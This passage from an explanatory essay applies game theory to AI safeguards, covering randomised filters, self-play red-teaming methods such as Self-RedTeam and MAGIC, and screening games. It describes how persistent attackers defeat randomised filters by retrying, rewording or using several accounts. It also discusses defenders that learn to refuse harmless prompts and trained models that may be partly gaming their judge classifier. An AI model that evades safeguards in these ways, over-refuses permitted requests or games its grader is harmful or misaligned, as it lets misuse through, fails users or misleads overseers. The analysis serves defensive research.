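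A defender can also make the random draws in advance. *Distributional Adversarial Loss (2024)* describes sampling several versions of a randomised classifier once, then taking their majority vote on every input. With high probability, the resulting fixed classifier has an error rate under attack closely related to that of the original. The number of versions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks.

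Even more simply, the company with filters A and B can run both on every request and block whatever either one blocks. That stops at least 90 per cent of X and 80 per cent of Y, compared with 60 per cent of each for the random draw. It also blocks every harmless request that either filter would block, and a later section includes these mistaken blocks in the payoffs.

### Attackers who try again

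All the figures so far are for single attempts. Suppose that A blocks a particular input and B passes it. Against A alone, the input never succeeds, however often the attacker sends it. If the company instead picks A or B at random for each request, with equal probability, the attacker succeeds once any request goes to B. The chance of this is 50 per cent on the first try, 75 per cent within two tries, 97 per cent within five and 99.9 per cent within ten. To keep the chance within ten tries below one half, the company must send less than about 6.7 per cent of requests to B.

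*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the nag factor, a term from research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker can resend the same input without improving it or knowing how the defence works. If a randomised defence stops an input with probability p on each try, it stops all of N independent tries with probability pᴺ. If the defender makes the random choice once and keeps it, that probability stays at p however many times the attacker tries. The fixed version is therefore at least as good on average, and better for any input that the randomised version stops only some of the time.

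After two tries with the same input, the half-and-half mixture's guarantee falls from 60 per cent to between 40 and 45 per cent, below the 55 per cent that filter C still blocks. The exact figure depends on how much the inputs that pass A overlap with those that pass B. With unlimited tries, an input succeeds if any filter in the mixture passes it, so the mixture's guarantee can be no higher than the lowest guarantee among its filters, which is B's 30 per cent.

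Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mention this kind of attacker but set the case aside because they are interested in a classifier's average performance over many inputs. The right measure depends on the harm. The average is suitable for a company that wants to reduce the volume of spam, but a company trying to keep one dangerous set of instructions from getting out cares about whether any attempt succeeds, and the single-try figure greatly understates that risk.

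The nag factor also depends on failed attempts having little consequence for the attacker. Suppose each blocked attempt has a 20 per cent chance of ending the attack for good, for example because the company closes the account and the attacker cannot open another. Under the even draw, the attacker's chance of eventual success is then 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), or about 83 per cent. If every blocked attempt ends the attack, the chance is 50 per cent, and the single-try analysis is correct. A random defence therefore depends heavily on monitoring that can detect blocked attempts and link those made by the same attacker.

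### Fixing the draw

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness wherever possible. They tested how much protection remains without it by making three published defences that add random noise to pictures use the same noise every time. One of these, randomised smoothing, labels many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. Its fixed version was about as accurate under attack as the random one once the vote included around five copies (the original uses 100), so the protection evidently came from the vote. For another defence, which adds noise and then refines the picture with a second process, the fixed and random versions performed almost identically.

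The third defence, DiffPure, uses an image-generating model to remove the added noise, and its results are less favourable to their argument. Accuracy under attack fell from 88 per cent with random noise to 67 per cent with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83 per cent, and three patterns matched the random version. But with three patterns, a persistent attacker also has three chances to succeed. Some of the 21 points lost may not have been real protection, since randomness can make a defence harder to test as well as harder to beat. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

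A company that randomises between filters can permanently assign each account to one filter. It can also use a secret rule that always sends the same input text to the same filter, or one that depends on both the account and the input. The table shows an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts if filter A blocks every version of the attack and filter B passes every version.

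| How the company draws | Same input, one account | Same input, ten accounts | Ten rewordings, one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw for each request | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Fixed for each account | 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| Fixed for each input | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Fixed for each account and input | 50% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Randomly assigning each account a permanent filter works only as long as accounts are hard to get. With two accounts, the attacker's chance of success rises to 75 per cent. Payment or identity checks can limit the number of accounts, but attackers can get round those limits by using stolen accounts or sharing their results with each other. Even an attacker with one account may find out which filter it has and switch attacks, which is the weakness of permanent splits described in the first section.

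If the draw is fixed for each input, an attacker gains nothing by trying the same text from more accounts, but can still reword it, because each new text gets its own draw. The company can make this harder by ignoring spelling, spacing and similar details when it assigns the filter, although a determined attacker will then change more of the text. Once an attacker finds an input that passes, people who copy it will also succeed every time until the company changes the rule, whereas with a fresh draw they would succeed only half the time.

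Rotation, in which the company changes the filter every week for everyone, has the same weakness, but attackers take longer to exploit it. If the company chooses the filter at random each week, an attacker who sends the same input once a week has a 99.9 per cent chance of success within ten weeks. The delay may still be useful if the attack loses its value quickly or the company uses the time to repair B. Rotation helps little if attackers can see which filter is running, a case covered in a later section.

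### Safeguards for language models

The gains for image classifiers do not necessarily carry over to language models. The gains from mixing in the previous section were already modest, and they were calculated for one attempt per attack. If an agent in Sakib and colleagues' tests reads the same hidden instruction twice, and the company picks at random between GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.3-70B each time, the success rate of attacks through tool outputs rises from about 17 to 24.5 per cent, above Ministral-3B's cap. As the number of readings grows, the rate approaches Llama-3.3-70B's 32.3 per cent.

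The defences that Chen and colleagues tested show the same effect. Two tries with the template search would succeed between 46 and 55 per cent of the time against the mixture of RA-LLM and Backdoor Alignment. That is higher than the cap for Backdoor Alignment alone.

These calculations assume that a given prompt always has the same result against a given model or defence. Language models' outputs are usually partly random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed later even against a single fixed safeguard. Retries would therefore also raise the figures for Ministral-3B and Backdoor Alignment, which makes the comparison less one-sided. Fixing the choice of safeguard also removes only part of the randomness that a persistent attacker can exploit.

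Some safeguards are themselves randomised. RA-LLM removes randomly chosen parts of a prompt and repeats its check several times, much as randomised smoothing labels noisy copies of a picture. By analogy with smoothing, most of RA-LLM's protection may come from combining the checks, in which case removing the same parts every time it runs would work about as well. We can't tell from Chen and colleagues' table or the image experiments whether this is so, but a company could easily test it by fixing the random seed.

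It is also unclear how large the gap in Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' formula is for language models. To measure it, researchers would need to know which prompts beat which safeguards and to search for prompts that beat several at once. Average success rates for separate attacks don't provide that information. Among the image defences, attacks transferred most easily between networks of similar design. Language models that share training data and methods may also have similar weaknesses, and none of the defences in Chen and colleagues' table reliably stopped the rewording attack.

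Choosing a safeguard at random is more promising when the attacker gets only one try and cannot tell which safeguard is in place. An instruction hidden in a document that an agent reads once is close to this case. On a chat service with free accounts, attackers can try repeatedly, so the company would usually do better to run several checks on every prompt, as far as users will tolerate the extra refusals.

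## Training attackers and defenders against each other

An equilibrium's guarantee can fail when testers find a new attack, as it did in the first section for the mixture of filters A and B when they found attack Z. To look for such gaps systematically, a company can solve the table, search for the attack that does the most damage against that solution, add that attack to the table and solve again. It can search for better safeguards in the same way.

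### The double oracle method

Game theorists call this routine the double oracle method. An oracle is any procedure that finds one side's best reply to a given mixture of the other side's options. The method starts with a small table, often with one option per side. Each round begins by finding the table's equilibrium. One oracle then finds the best policy against the attacker's mixture, the other finds the best attack against the company's mixture, and any new policy or attack is added to the table. The method stops when neither reply improves its own side's payoff. If the oracles are perfect, the final mixtures are an equilibrium of the whole game, including the options never added to the table.

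Exploitability measures how far a pair of mixtures is from equilibrium. It adds up what each side could gain by switching to its best reply while the other side's mixture stays fixed. In a zero-sum game, this equals the highest payoff the company could get against the attacker's mixture minus the lowest payoff the company's mixture could get against any attack. These two payoffs are the upper and lower bounds on the game's value from the first section. Exploitability is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium.

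Suppose the company starts with filter A and attack X, and at first its search for attacks can find only X and Y. The last three rows of the table show what happens once a better search finds Z.

| Filters in table | Attacks in table | Equilibrium of the table | Company's best reply | Attacker's best reply | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | A against X | A, 90 | Y, 40 | 50 |
| A | X, Y | A against Y | B, 80 | Y, 40 | 40 |
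| A, B | X, Y | half A, half B against 0.4 X, 0.6 Y | A or B, 60 | X or Y, 60 | 0 |
| A, B | X, Y (Z now known) | as above | A or B, 60 | Z, 22.5 | 37.5 |
| A, B | X, Y, Z | B against Z | C, 50 | Z, 25 | 25 |
| A, B, C | X, Y, Z | C against Z | C, 50 | Z, 50 | 0 |

In the third row, the method stops with a computed exploitability of zero, although the true figure was already 37.5. An oracle that misses a good reply can only make exploitability look lower than it is, so a low figure means little unless the search for replies was strong.

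The method also has to keep old options in the table. If each side replied only to the other's latest choice, the two would repeat the cycle of replies from the first section forever. Keeping them all prevents this because the company has to find a mixture that does well against both attacks at once.

Nobody can list every language model or every prompt, so exact oracles are impractical for real systems. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) instead use reinforcement learning to train a new model against opponents drawn from the current mixture. The new model becomes a row or column in the table. The method fills in the missing entries by playing the models against each other, then solves the table again. The new model is only the best reply that training found, so a better one may exist. In the Go experiments described earlier, for example, KataGo still lost to new adversaries after nine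 rounds of alternating training.

### The Red Teaming Game

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of this approach to language models. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In the paper's Red Teaming Game, a red model tries to draw harmful text out of a blue model over several turns of conversation. A third model scores each exchange for toxicity, and the red model gains what the blue model loses.

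They wanted to avoid mode collapse, in which an attacker trained against a fixed defender finds one trick and repeats it. In an earlier experiment they cite, 55 per cent of such an attacker's questions were about stealing and 23 per cent about killing. A defender that keeps changing makes any single trick less effective.

The game has two levels. Each word or part of a word is a decision within a sentence, and each sentence is a move in the conversation. Solving the whole game directly would mean searching the entire vocabulary at every step, so Ma and colleagues use a version of PSRO in which each option is a whole model. Training also gives a new red model a bonus for output that differs in meaning from that of existing red models. Ma and colleagues prove that the method approaches an approximate equilibrium if this bonus shrinks to zero over time and certain other conditions hold. The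 proof applies in the limit of a long process, and the experiments used models with three billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

They also claim that the game has the geometry of a spinning top, with the most cycling among players of middling strength, and conclude that a varied population of attackers is necessary. Their evidence is how the spread of payoffs changed during training. This is weaker than the cluster sizes and counts of three-player cycles that researchers used for chess, because payoffs can spread out and narrow again in a game with no cycles. Red models also never play each other, so, like the filters, they can't form a cycle among themselves. But the case for varied attackers doesn't depend on the spinning top, because a defender trained against one trick may fail against the next.

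### A theorem about safe responses

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, present a simpler training method called Self-RedTeam. (A different team, whose first author is also called Liu, ran the leaderboard experiment with copied prompts.) A single language model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites a prompt to get past the safeguards, and as defender, it answers the rewritten prompt. Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt.

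The theorem has three premises:

1. The game is zero-sum. A judge scores each response between −1 and 1, the defender receives the score and the attacker receives its negative. Harmful responses score −1 and safe ones score zero or more.
2. The defender can always refuse, and a refusal scores zero.
3. The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives a harmful response to some prompt. An attacker who always sent that prompt would give the defender a payoff of −1. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium payoff is −1. But the defender could get zero against the same attacker by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its strategy, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

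We can also read the theorem as a guarantee. Imagine a payoff table with one column for every possible prompt. Refusing everything gives a row of zeros, so the value of the game is at least zero. An equilibrium strategy guarantees the defender at least the game's value in every column, including those for prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends. The theorem assumes that the table includes every prompt, so the defender, unlike the company with its filters, can't face an attack that the table leaves out.

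### What Self-RedTeam achieved

The actual training gives the defender points for avoiding harmful answers, and further points for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The attacker loses whatever the defender gains on both counts. It also gets points for following a format and for preserving the intent of the original prompt. These extra rewards mean that the full game isn't zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat them as soft constraints on which strategies are allowed. (The next section covers AdvGame, which abandons opposite payoffs deliberately.)

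Half of the 26,000 starting prompts were harmless. Without them, a defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker rewrites some of these harmless prompts to look suspicious and scores if the defender refuses them. Both the attacker and the defender can reason in private before they write.

The table shows results before and after training for models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The first two columns of results come from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and of harmless requests that look harmful. The last column gives the success rate of a separate attack agent that plans over several turns. All figures are percentages.

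| Model | Harmful answers to disguised requests | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | Multi-turn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 88 → 62 |
| Qwen 7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 88 → 80 |
| Qwen 14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 76 → 66 |
| Llama 8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | not given |
| Llama 8B, safety training removed | 99.1 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 80.6 | not given |

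Training increased refusals of suspicious-looking harmless requests only slightly for the Qwen models, but more for the Llama models. The ordinary Llama model refused 1.6 per cent of these requests before training and 6.4 per cent afterwards. The version without safety training went from 0.8 to 19.4 per cent. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, every model except the Llama version without safety training answered slightly more prompts than before.

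Training on the game alone also made the model worse at conversation. Qwen 14B's win rate against GPT-4o on a general test of following instructions fell from 37 to 21 per cent. Liu and colleagues restored it to 38 per cent by mixing in ordinary examples of good answers, but the rate of harmful answers to disguised requests then rose from 27 to 37 per cent. The table shows results for the version trained with these examples.

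The attacker found more varied attacks when the defender was trained alongside it. A single tactic accounted for 86 per cent of its attacks against a fixed defender, whereas no tactic exceeded 30 per cent under self-play. This variety seems to have helped the defender. A Qwen 14B model trained on fixed attacks gave harmful answers to 50.5 per cent of disguised requests, compared with 37.2 per cent for one trained through self-play with the same added examples.

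Two other teams have since tested Self-RedTeam while proposing rivals to it: La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, and Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*. All three teams report what percentage of answers to WildJailbreak's disguised requests were harmful.

| Tested by | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4 → 48.9 | 74.2 → 37.2 |
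| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7 → 72.6 | 84.5 → 66.1 |
| Wen and colleagues | 70.1 → 44.2 | 58.3 → 40.2 |

Every team found an improvement, but the rivals' figures for the 14B model show a drop of about 18 points, half of the original 37. The disagreement about the untrained models shows that the teams used different judges or settings, so we can't tell from the table which figure is right. The table suggests that the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

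### Always refusing, and agreeing with oneself

La Malfa and colleagues make two objections to Self-RedTeam. One is that the theorem's equilibria include a useless defender. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts, for which no safe response scores above zero. A defender that refuses everything then cannot improve its score, and the attacker cannot improve its own because every prompt scores zero against constant refusal. The pair is therefore an equilibrium. The same attacker also forms an equilibrium with an ideal defender, which refuses malicious prompts and answers all others as helpfully as possible.

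Both equilibria have a value of zero, since all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, but a company would still care which one it reached. The two defenders differ only in how they treat harmless users, and the value does not reflect this difference because the equilibrium attacker never sends a harmless prompt.

The objection is correct about the game in the theorem, but the rewards used in training are different. Suppose that avoiding harm is worth 1 point and correct refusal behaviour 0.5, with the same amounts deducted for failure. The defender's payoffs are then:

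| Prompt | Safe answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The theorem's argument still works, since refusing everything scores at least 0.5 and a harmful answer always scores below zero. But refusing everything is no longer a best reply when half of the prompts are harmless, because the defender gives up a point on every harmless prompt it could have answered safely.

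The defender may still refuse too often when it can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. If a share h of similar-looking prompts is harmful, and answering those would do harm, refusing them all scores 0.5 + h on average and answering them all scores 1.5 − 3h, so refusing is better whenever h exceeds one quarter. Training with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts can raise h above one quarter, even if only one in a hundred such prompts from real users is harmful.

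Liu and colleagues saw this danger in their own tests. When they trained the ordinary Llama model by self-play without private reasoning, it answered only 53 per cent of the suspicious-looking harmless requests. A rival training method without self-play reduced the same model's answer rate on XSTest from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent, making it very close to the useless defender.

La Malfa and colleagues' other objection is that one model cannot really oppose itself. After each attack, training makes the output of whichever role won, attacker or defender, more likely and the other role's output less likely. Because both updates change the same weights, they argue, the roles interfere with each other. The model settles on attacks it can handle, which no longer test the defender, an effect they call self-consistency.

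The two roles interfere only if changing how the model attacks also changes how it defends. The four effects alone don't establish this, since two separate models would learn the same lessons from the same results. The roles receive different instructions, and a large network can behave very differently under different instructions, so how much they interfere has to be tested by experiment.

### Separate attackers and defenders

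La Malfa and colleagues' remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and trains separate additional weights for the attacker and the defender. These weights amount to about 1 to 3 per cent of the model's size. Both roles still use the frozen model, but training one does not change the other's additional weights.

In a test with 100 harmful requests against the original Qwen model, the new attackers succeeded 35 per cent of the time at 3B and 24 per cent at 7B, compared with 18 and 9 per cent for Self-RedTeam's attackers. Self-consistency does not explain all of this gap, because the smaller Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote remarks about how to improve the prompt instead of an attack.

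It is less clear whether stronger attackers produced better defenders. The table gives La Malfa and colleagues' percentages of harmful answers to disguised requests from two collections.

| Model | WildGuardTest: original | Self-RedTeam | Separate roles | WildJailbreak: original | Self-RedTeam | Separate roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 28.2 | 23.4 | 12.2 | 94.9 | 88.5 | 72.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 27.9 | 17.8 | 16.9 | 89.7 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
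| Qwen 14B | 14.6 | 11.6 | 13.1 | 84.5 | 66.1 | 70.6 |

Separating the roles clearly helps at 3B and gives mixed results at 7B. At 14B, Self-RedTeam does better on most measures of harm. If sharing weights removed the pressure on the defender, the 7B defender should benefit from facing an attacker that succeeds more than twice as often, but it hardly does. Larger models may have enough capacity to keep the roles apart, or small additions may limit how much a large model can learn. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it changes both whether weights are shared and how many are trained. Training two full-sized models, one for each role, would be a cleaner comparison.

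The effect on refusals is also uncertain. At 3B, the original model answered 96.0 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 93.2 per cent for Self-RedTeam and 95.2 per cent for the version with separate roles. At 7B, Self-RedTeam answered 88.8 per cent, but La Malfa and colleagues give two figures for their own model, 88.4 and 91.5 per cent, so it is unclear which model answered more.

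### MAGIC and safety for each response

MAGIC, the method that Wen and colleagues propose, does use two full models. It first teaches the attacker 20 ways of rewriting a prompt, then alternates between training the defender against a frozen attacker and training the attacker against a frozen defender. Its theory treats the game as sequential, with the attacker sending a prompt and the defender replying after seeing it. (A later section covers the reverse order, in which the defender commits to a policy first.)

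The appropriate solution for such a game is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Wen and colleagues prove that such a defender gives only safe responses. A best reply uses only the highest-scoring responses available. Harmful responses score below zero and a refusal scores at least zero, so a best reply never includes a harmful response.

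They contrast this with Self-RedTeam's theorem. If a defender chooses its responses at random, the theorem shows only that its average score is not negative. For example, a defender averages 0.2 if it gives an excellent answer worth 1 point 60 per cent of the time and a harmful one worth −1 point the other 40 per cent.

An ordinary Nash equilibrium already requires a best reply to any prompt that the attacker sends with positive probability, so every response to those prompts is safe. On a malicious prompt, no safe response scores above zero, so a single harmful response would pull the average below zero. Wen and colleagues' stronger result therefore adds something only for prompts that the attacker never uses and to which a good answer scores more than a refusal. A question with both innocent and dangerous uses might be one.

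Wen and colleagues prove that a defender which always gives the highest-scoring response always gives a safe one, provided that a safe response is available and the scores are right. The proof is simpler than the language of equilibrium suggests, because it doesn't involve the attacker. The hard part is training such a defender, and they accept that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models.

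MAGIC's defender resisted attacks much better than Self-RedTeam's. On WildJailbreak, Qwen 14B gave harmful answers 58.3 per cent of the time before training, 40.2 per cent after Self-RedTeam and 7.6 per cent after MAGIC. But the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the MAGIC model answered fell from 93.6 to 88.8 per cent, and its win rate on an instruction-following test fell from 38 to 31 per cent. In a multi-turn test of the 7B model that counted an attack as successful if any of ten strategies worked, the success rate fell only from 94.9 to 85.4 per cent.

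Wen and colleagues found that training the attacker had a different effect from the one Liu and colleagues reported. When they kept the attacker fixed while training the 7B defender, the defender gave harmful answers on WildJailbreak 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 19.8 per cent under the full method, which also trains the attacker. But it answered only 81.2 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 94.5 per cent under the full method. In this experiment, training the attacker made the defender better at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones but less resistant to attack.

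Neither MAGIC nor Self-RedTeam keeps a table of past opponents as PSRO does. The defender trains against the current attacker, so in either method it could learn to stop one attack while forgetting how to stop an earlier one. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other and report that the contest gradually stabilised. This check is useful, but it covers only the attackers produced in that training run.

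### What the guarantee is worth after training

Real training stops before it reaches an exact equilibrium, so a useful theorem should give a guarantee that weakens gradually as exploitability rises, as Self-RedTeam's does. If exploitability is e, the defender's average score on any prompt is at least −e, because it could score zero by refusing everything. On a malicious prompt, a harmful response scores −1 and a safe one scores zero, so the chance of a harmful response is at most e. If exploitability is 0.05, that chance is at most 5 per cent per attempt, but an attacker who can send the same prompt 20 times, with a fresh response each time, could have up to a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful response.

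The trained models are far from that level. If a malicious prompt always gets a harmful response, the defender's guarantee is −1 and exploitability is at least 1. The Qwen 14B model trained by Self-RedTeam gave harmful answers to 37 per cent of WildJailbreak's disguised requests. This far from equilibrium, the theorem does not rule out any response to a malicious prompt. Liu and colleagues say that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. They also point out that the defender's success rate at avoiding harmful answers approached 100 per cent during training. It achieved this against its own attacker, which is evidently a much weaker oracle than the people and programs that wrote the benchmark's attacks.

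Even at an exact equilibrium, the theorem would guarantee only responses that the judge scores as safe, and the judge can be wrong. If it scores a safe answer as harmful, the attacker is rewarded, which encourages it to find more such prompts and teaches the defender to refuse them. If it scores a harmful answer as safe, the attacker gets no reward, so training does not encourage it to find more prompts that expose the same error.

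Liu and colleagues offer evidence that their gains do not depend on one judge. A model they trained with Qwen3Guard as the judge, instead of the usual WildGuard, also improved when WildGuard scored it. Their models still showed better resistance to attacks when HarmBench's own classifier or GPT-4o did the scoring. The whole improvement is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the judge, but results from Wen and colleagues suggest that part of it may be. Wen and colleagues tested Qwen 7B on undisguised harmful requests from HarmBench, using two judges. The figures are percentages of harmful answers.

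| Defender | Judge: Qwen3Guard | Judge: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7 | 19.4 |
| MAGIC | 1.9 | 13.4 |

The judges' results nearly match for the original model but differ widely for both trained ones. MAGIC removed more than nine tenths of the harmful answers according to Qwen3Guard, which also supplied MAGIC's training rewards, but about half according to GPT-4o. The two tests ran on different software, so differences in settings may explain some of the gap, and GPT-4o's judgments may be the wrong ones. But we would expect a gap to appear only after training if the models had partly learned to write answers that classifiers like Qwen3Guard accept.

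A company can still use these methods to extend its payoff table. Each trained attacker can add new columns and each trained defender a new row, and the company can fill in the entries by testing every defender against every attacker. The final comparison should use attackers that were not involved in the training. Human reviewers should also check a sample of the answers that the judge passed as safe, because the training did not reward attackers for producing harmful answers that the judge missed.

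## When the two sides' payoffs are not opposite

A company that checks requests for misuse pays for the checks even when nobody attacks, and its filters block some harmless users. Attackers have their own expenses, and they may want money, information or attention more than they want to hurt the company. So the game between them is not zero-sum.

The defender's losses from blocking harmless requests can be enough to change which policy is best. Running both filters A and B on every request stops at least 80 per cent of attack Y, compared with 60 per cent when the company picks one at random. Assume that each filter also blocks a different 2 per cent of harmless requests, so together they block 4 per cent. If one request in 1,000 is an attack of class Y, running both filters on 1,000 requests stops an extra 0.2 attacks on average and blocks an extra 20 harmless requests. Running both is worthwhile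 only if a missed attack does at least 100 times as much damage as a blocked harmless request.

The defence that Sakib and colleagues tested, which withholds some tool descriptions from an AI agent, has a similar break-even point. It cut the success rate of attacks made through tool descriptions from 51.1 per cent to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed by 37.5 percentage points. If one task in 100 contains such an attack, the defence is worthwhile only when a successful attack does at least 73 times as much harm as an unfinished task.

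A company can include these costs in its payoff table and still assume that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. The analysis changes more when the game also includes the attacker's own costs and gains.

### A screening game

Suppose a company can screen each application for access to a model, at a cost of 5. Screening stops any attack, but the company loses 100 if an unscreened applicant attacks. An applicant who attacks gains 10 if unscreened and loses 30 if screened (for example, because it faces prosecution). An applicant who stays away gets 0. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. The company's payoff comes first in each cell.

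| | Attack | Stay away |
|---|---|---|
| **Screen** | −5, −30 | −5, 0 |
| **Don't screen** | −100, 10 | 0, 0 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If the company always screens, the attacker stays away, so the company would rather stop screening and save the 5. If it never screens, the attacker attacks, so the company would rather screen.

In the mixed equilibrium, each side's probabilities must make the other side indifferent between its two options. If the company screens with probability s, an attack is worth as much as staying away when

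10(1 − s) − 30s = 0, which gives s = 0.25.

If the attacker attacks with probability t, the company is indifferent when the cost of screening equals the expected damage from not screening:

5 = 100t, which gives t = 0.05.

The company therefore screens 25 per cent of applications and the attacker attacks 5 per cent of the time. The company's expected loss is 5, and the attacker breaks even.

### Why a heavier penalty leaves the attack rate unchanged

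If the penalty for a screened attack rises from 30 to 90, the attacker's condition becomes 10(1 − s) − 90s = 0, and the screening rate falls to 10 per cent. The attack rate stays at 5 per cent because the company's condition contains only its own payoffs, which have not changed.

| Penalty | Applications screened | Attack rate | Successful attacks per 100 applications | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
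| 30 | 25% | 5% | 3.75 | 5 |
| 90 | 10% | 5% | 4.5 | 5 |

The heavier penalty makes attacks less attractive, so the company cuts screening until attacks are just worth trying again. It spends 0.75 less per application on screening but loses 0.75 more to attacks, because more attacks succeed. To lower the attack rate, the company would have to change its own payoffs. For instance, if screening cost 2 instead of 5, the equilibrium attack rate would be 2 per cent.

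Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, drew this conclusion from a game between criminals and the police. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that a larger gain from crime has no impact on crime either, then re-examines the puzzle with evolutionary game theory. In the screening game, doubling the attacker's gain to 20 raises the screening rate to 40 per cent and leaves the attack rate at 5 per cent.

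Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied to Tsebelis that his argument holds only in some games. One exception is when screening is too weak to deter anyone at the old penalty. Suppose screening catches only 20 per cent of attacks. With a penalty of 30, an attacker who is certain to face screening still gains 2 on average, so it always attacks, and the company always screens and loses 85 on average. With a penalty of 90, full screening would make attacks unprofitable. The equilibrium is then mixed. The company screens 50 per cent of the time, the attacker attacks 25 per cent of the time, and the company loses 25 on average.

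The result also depends on the company cutting its screening when the penalty rises. If it kept screening 25 per cent of applications, the attacker would lose an average of 15 per attack and attacks would stop. But once they stopped, the company would be tempted to screen less. A company that can commit to a screening rate and announce it avoids this problem, as the next section explains.

### The guarantee and the equilibrium payoff

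In a zero-sum game, a player's equilibrium strategy also gives it the best guarantee. In other games, a different strategy may give the best guarantee. In the screening game, the company gets its best guarantee by screening every application, and it then loses exactly 5 whatever the attacker does. If it follows its equilibrium strategy of screening 25 per cent, it also loses 5 on average, but only if the attack rate is 5 per cent. Its average loss is 1.25 if nobody attacks and 76.25 if everyone does.

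Game theorists call the strategy with the best guarantee the maximin strategy, because it maximises the player's minimum payoff. *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (Aumann and Maschler, 1972) discusses a game that raises the same question. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, gives an equivalent version:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

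In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses Top with probability 3/4 and the column player chooses each column half the time, for expected payoffs of 3 and 4. But each player can guarantee the same expected payoff with a maximin strategy. The row player does this by choosing each row half the time, and the column player by choosing Left with probability 1/4. The row player's equilibrium strategy lacks this guarantee, since it gives only 2 on average if the column player always chooses Right. Ismail reports that Aumann and Maschler were unsure what to recommend but thought the maximin strategies seemed preferable, and that John Harsanyi had argued in 1966 that players should use them.

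Tennenholtz (2002), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, shows that this is common in small games. His theorem covers games in which each player has two options, neither option dominates the other, and a player's two options never tie against the same choice by the opponent. If a player's maximin strategy in such a game is mixed, its guarantee equals its expected payoff in a Nash equilibrium. Both figures depend only on the player's own payoffs. If these are w and x in one row and y and z in the other, the guarantee and the equilibrium payoff are both

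(wz − xy) / (w − x − y + z).

For filters A and B, the formula gives (90 × 80 − 40 × 30) / 100 = 60 per cent, the value found in the first section. The company can therefore guarantee 60 per cent without knowing what the attacker wants. Suppose that the attacker gains twice as much from an unblocked Y input as from an unblocked X input, while the company cares only about the share it blocks. In equilibrium, the company then uses A with probability 3/14 instead of 1/2. It still expects to block 60 per cent, but if every attacker used X, it would block only 43 per cent.

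The equality can fail when the maximin strategy is pure. In Tennenholtz's counterexample, the first row gives the row player 100 in the first column and 40 in the second, while the second row gives 60 and 50. The row player can guarantee 50 by always choosing the second row, but its expected payoff is 52 in the only equilibrium, where it chooses each row half the time. If the column player always picks the second column, the row player's expected payoff from that equilibrium strategy is only 45, which is 5 less than it could have guaranteed.

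Tennenholtz measures how much a player gives up for safety in larger games by comparing the payoff the player can guarantee with the player's lowest equilibrium payoff. In a model where many users share two communication lines, a user can guarantee about 8/9 of that equilibrium payoff. In a simple auction model, the guarantee may be as little as 37 per cent of it. A company could calculate the same ratio for its own policies, but it would need to measure payoffs from a sensible zero point, because adding a constant to every payoff changes the ratio.

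A cautious policy can also do better than its guarantee. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, stress that a maximin player's actual payoff depends on what the other player does. If screening catches 80 per cent of attacks, the company loses 6.25 in equilibrium and 25 in the worst case if it always screens. But an attacker who expects to be screened every time would lose 22 on average by attacking, and if the attacker stays away, the company loses only 5. Hargreaves Heap and Seven also show that in some games both players do strictly better with maximin strategies than in any equilibrium. This advantage can survive small changes in the payoffs only if at least one player has three or more options.

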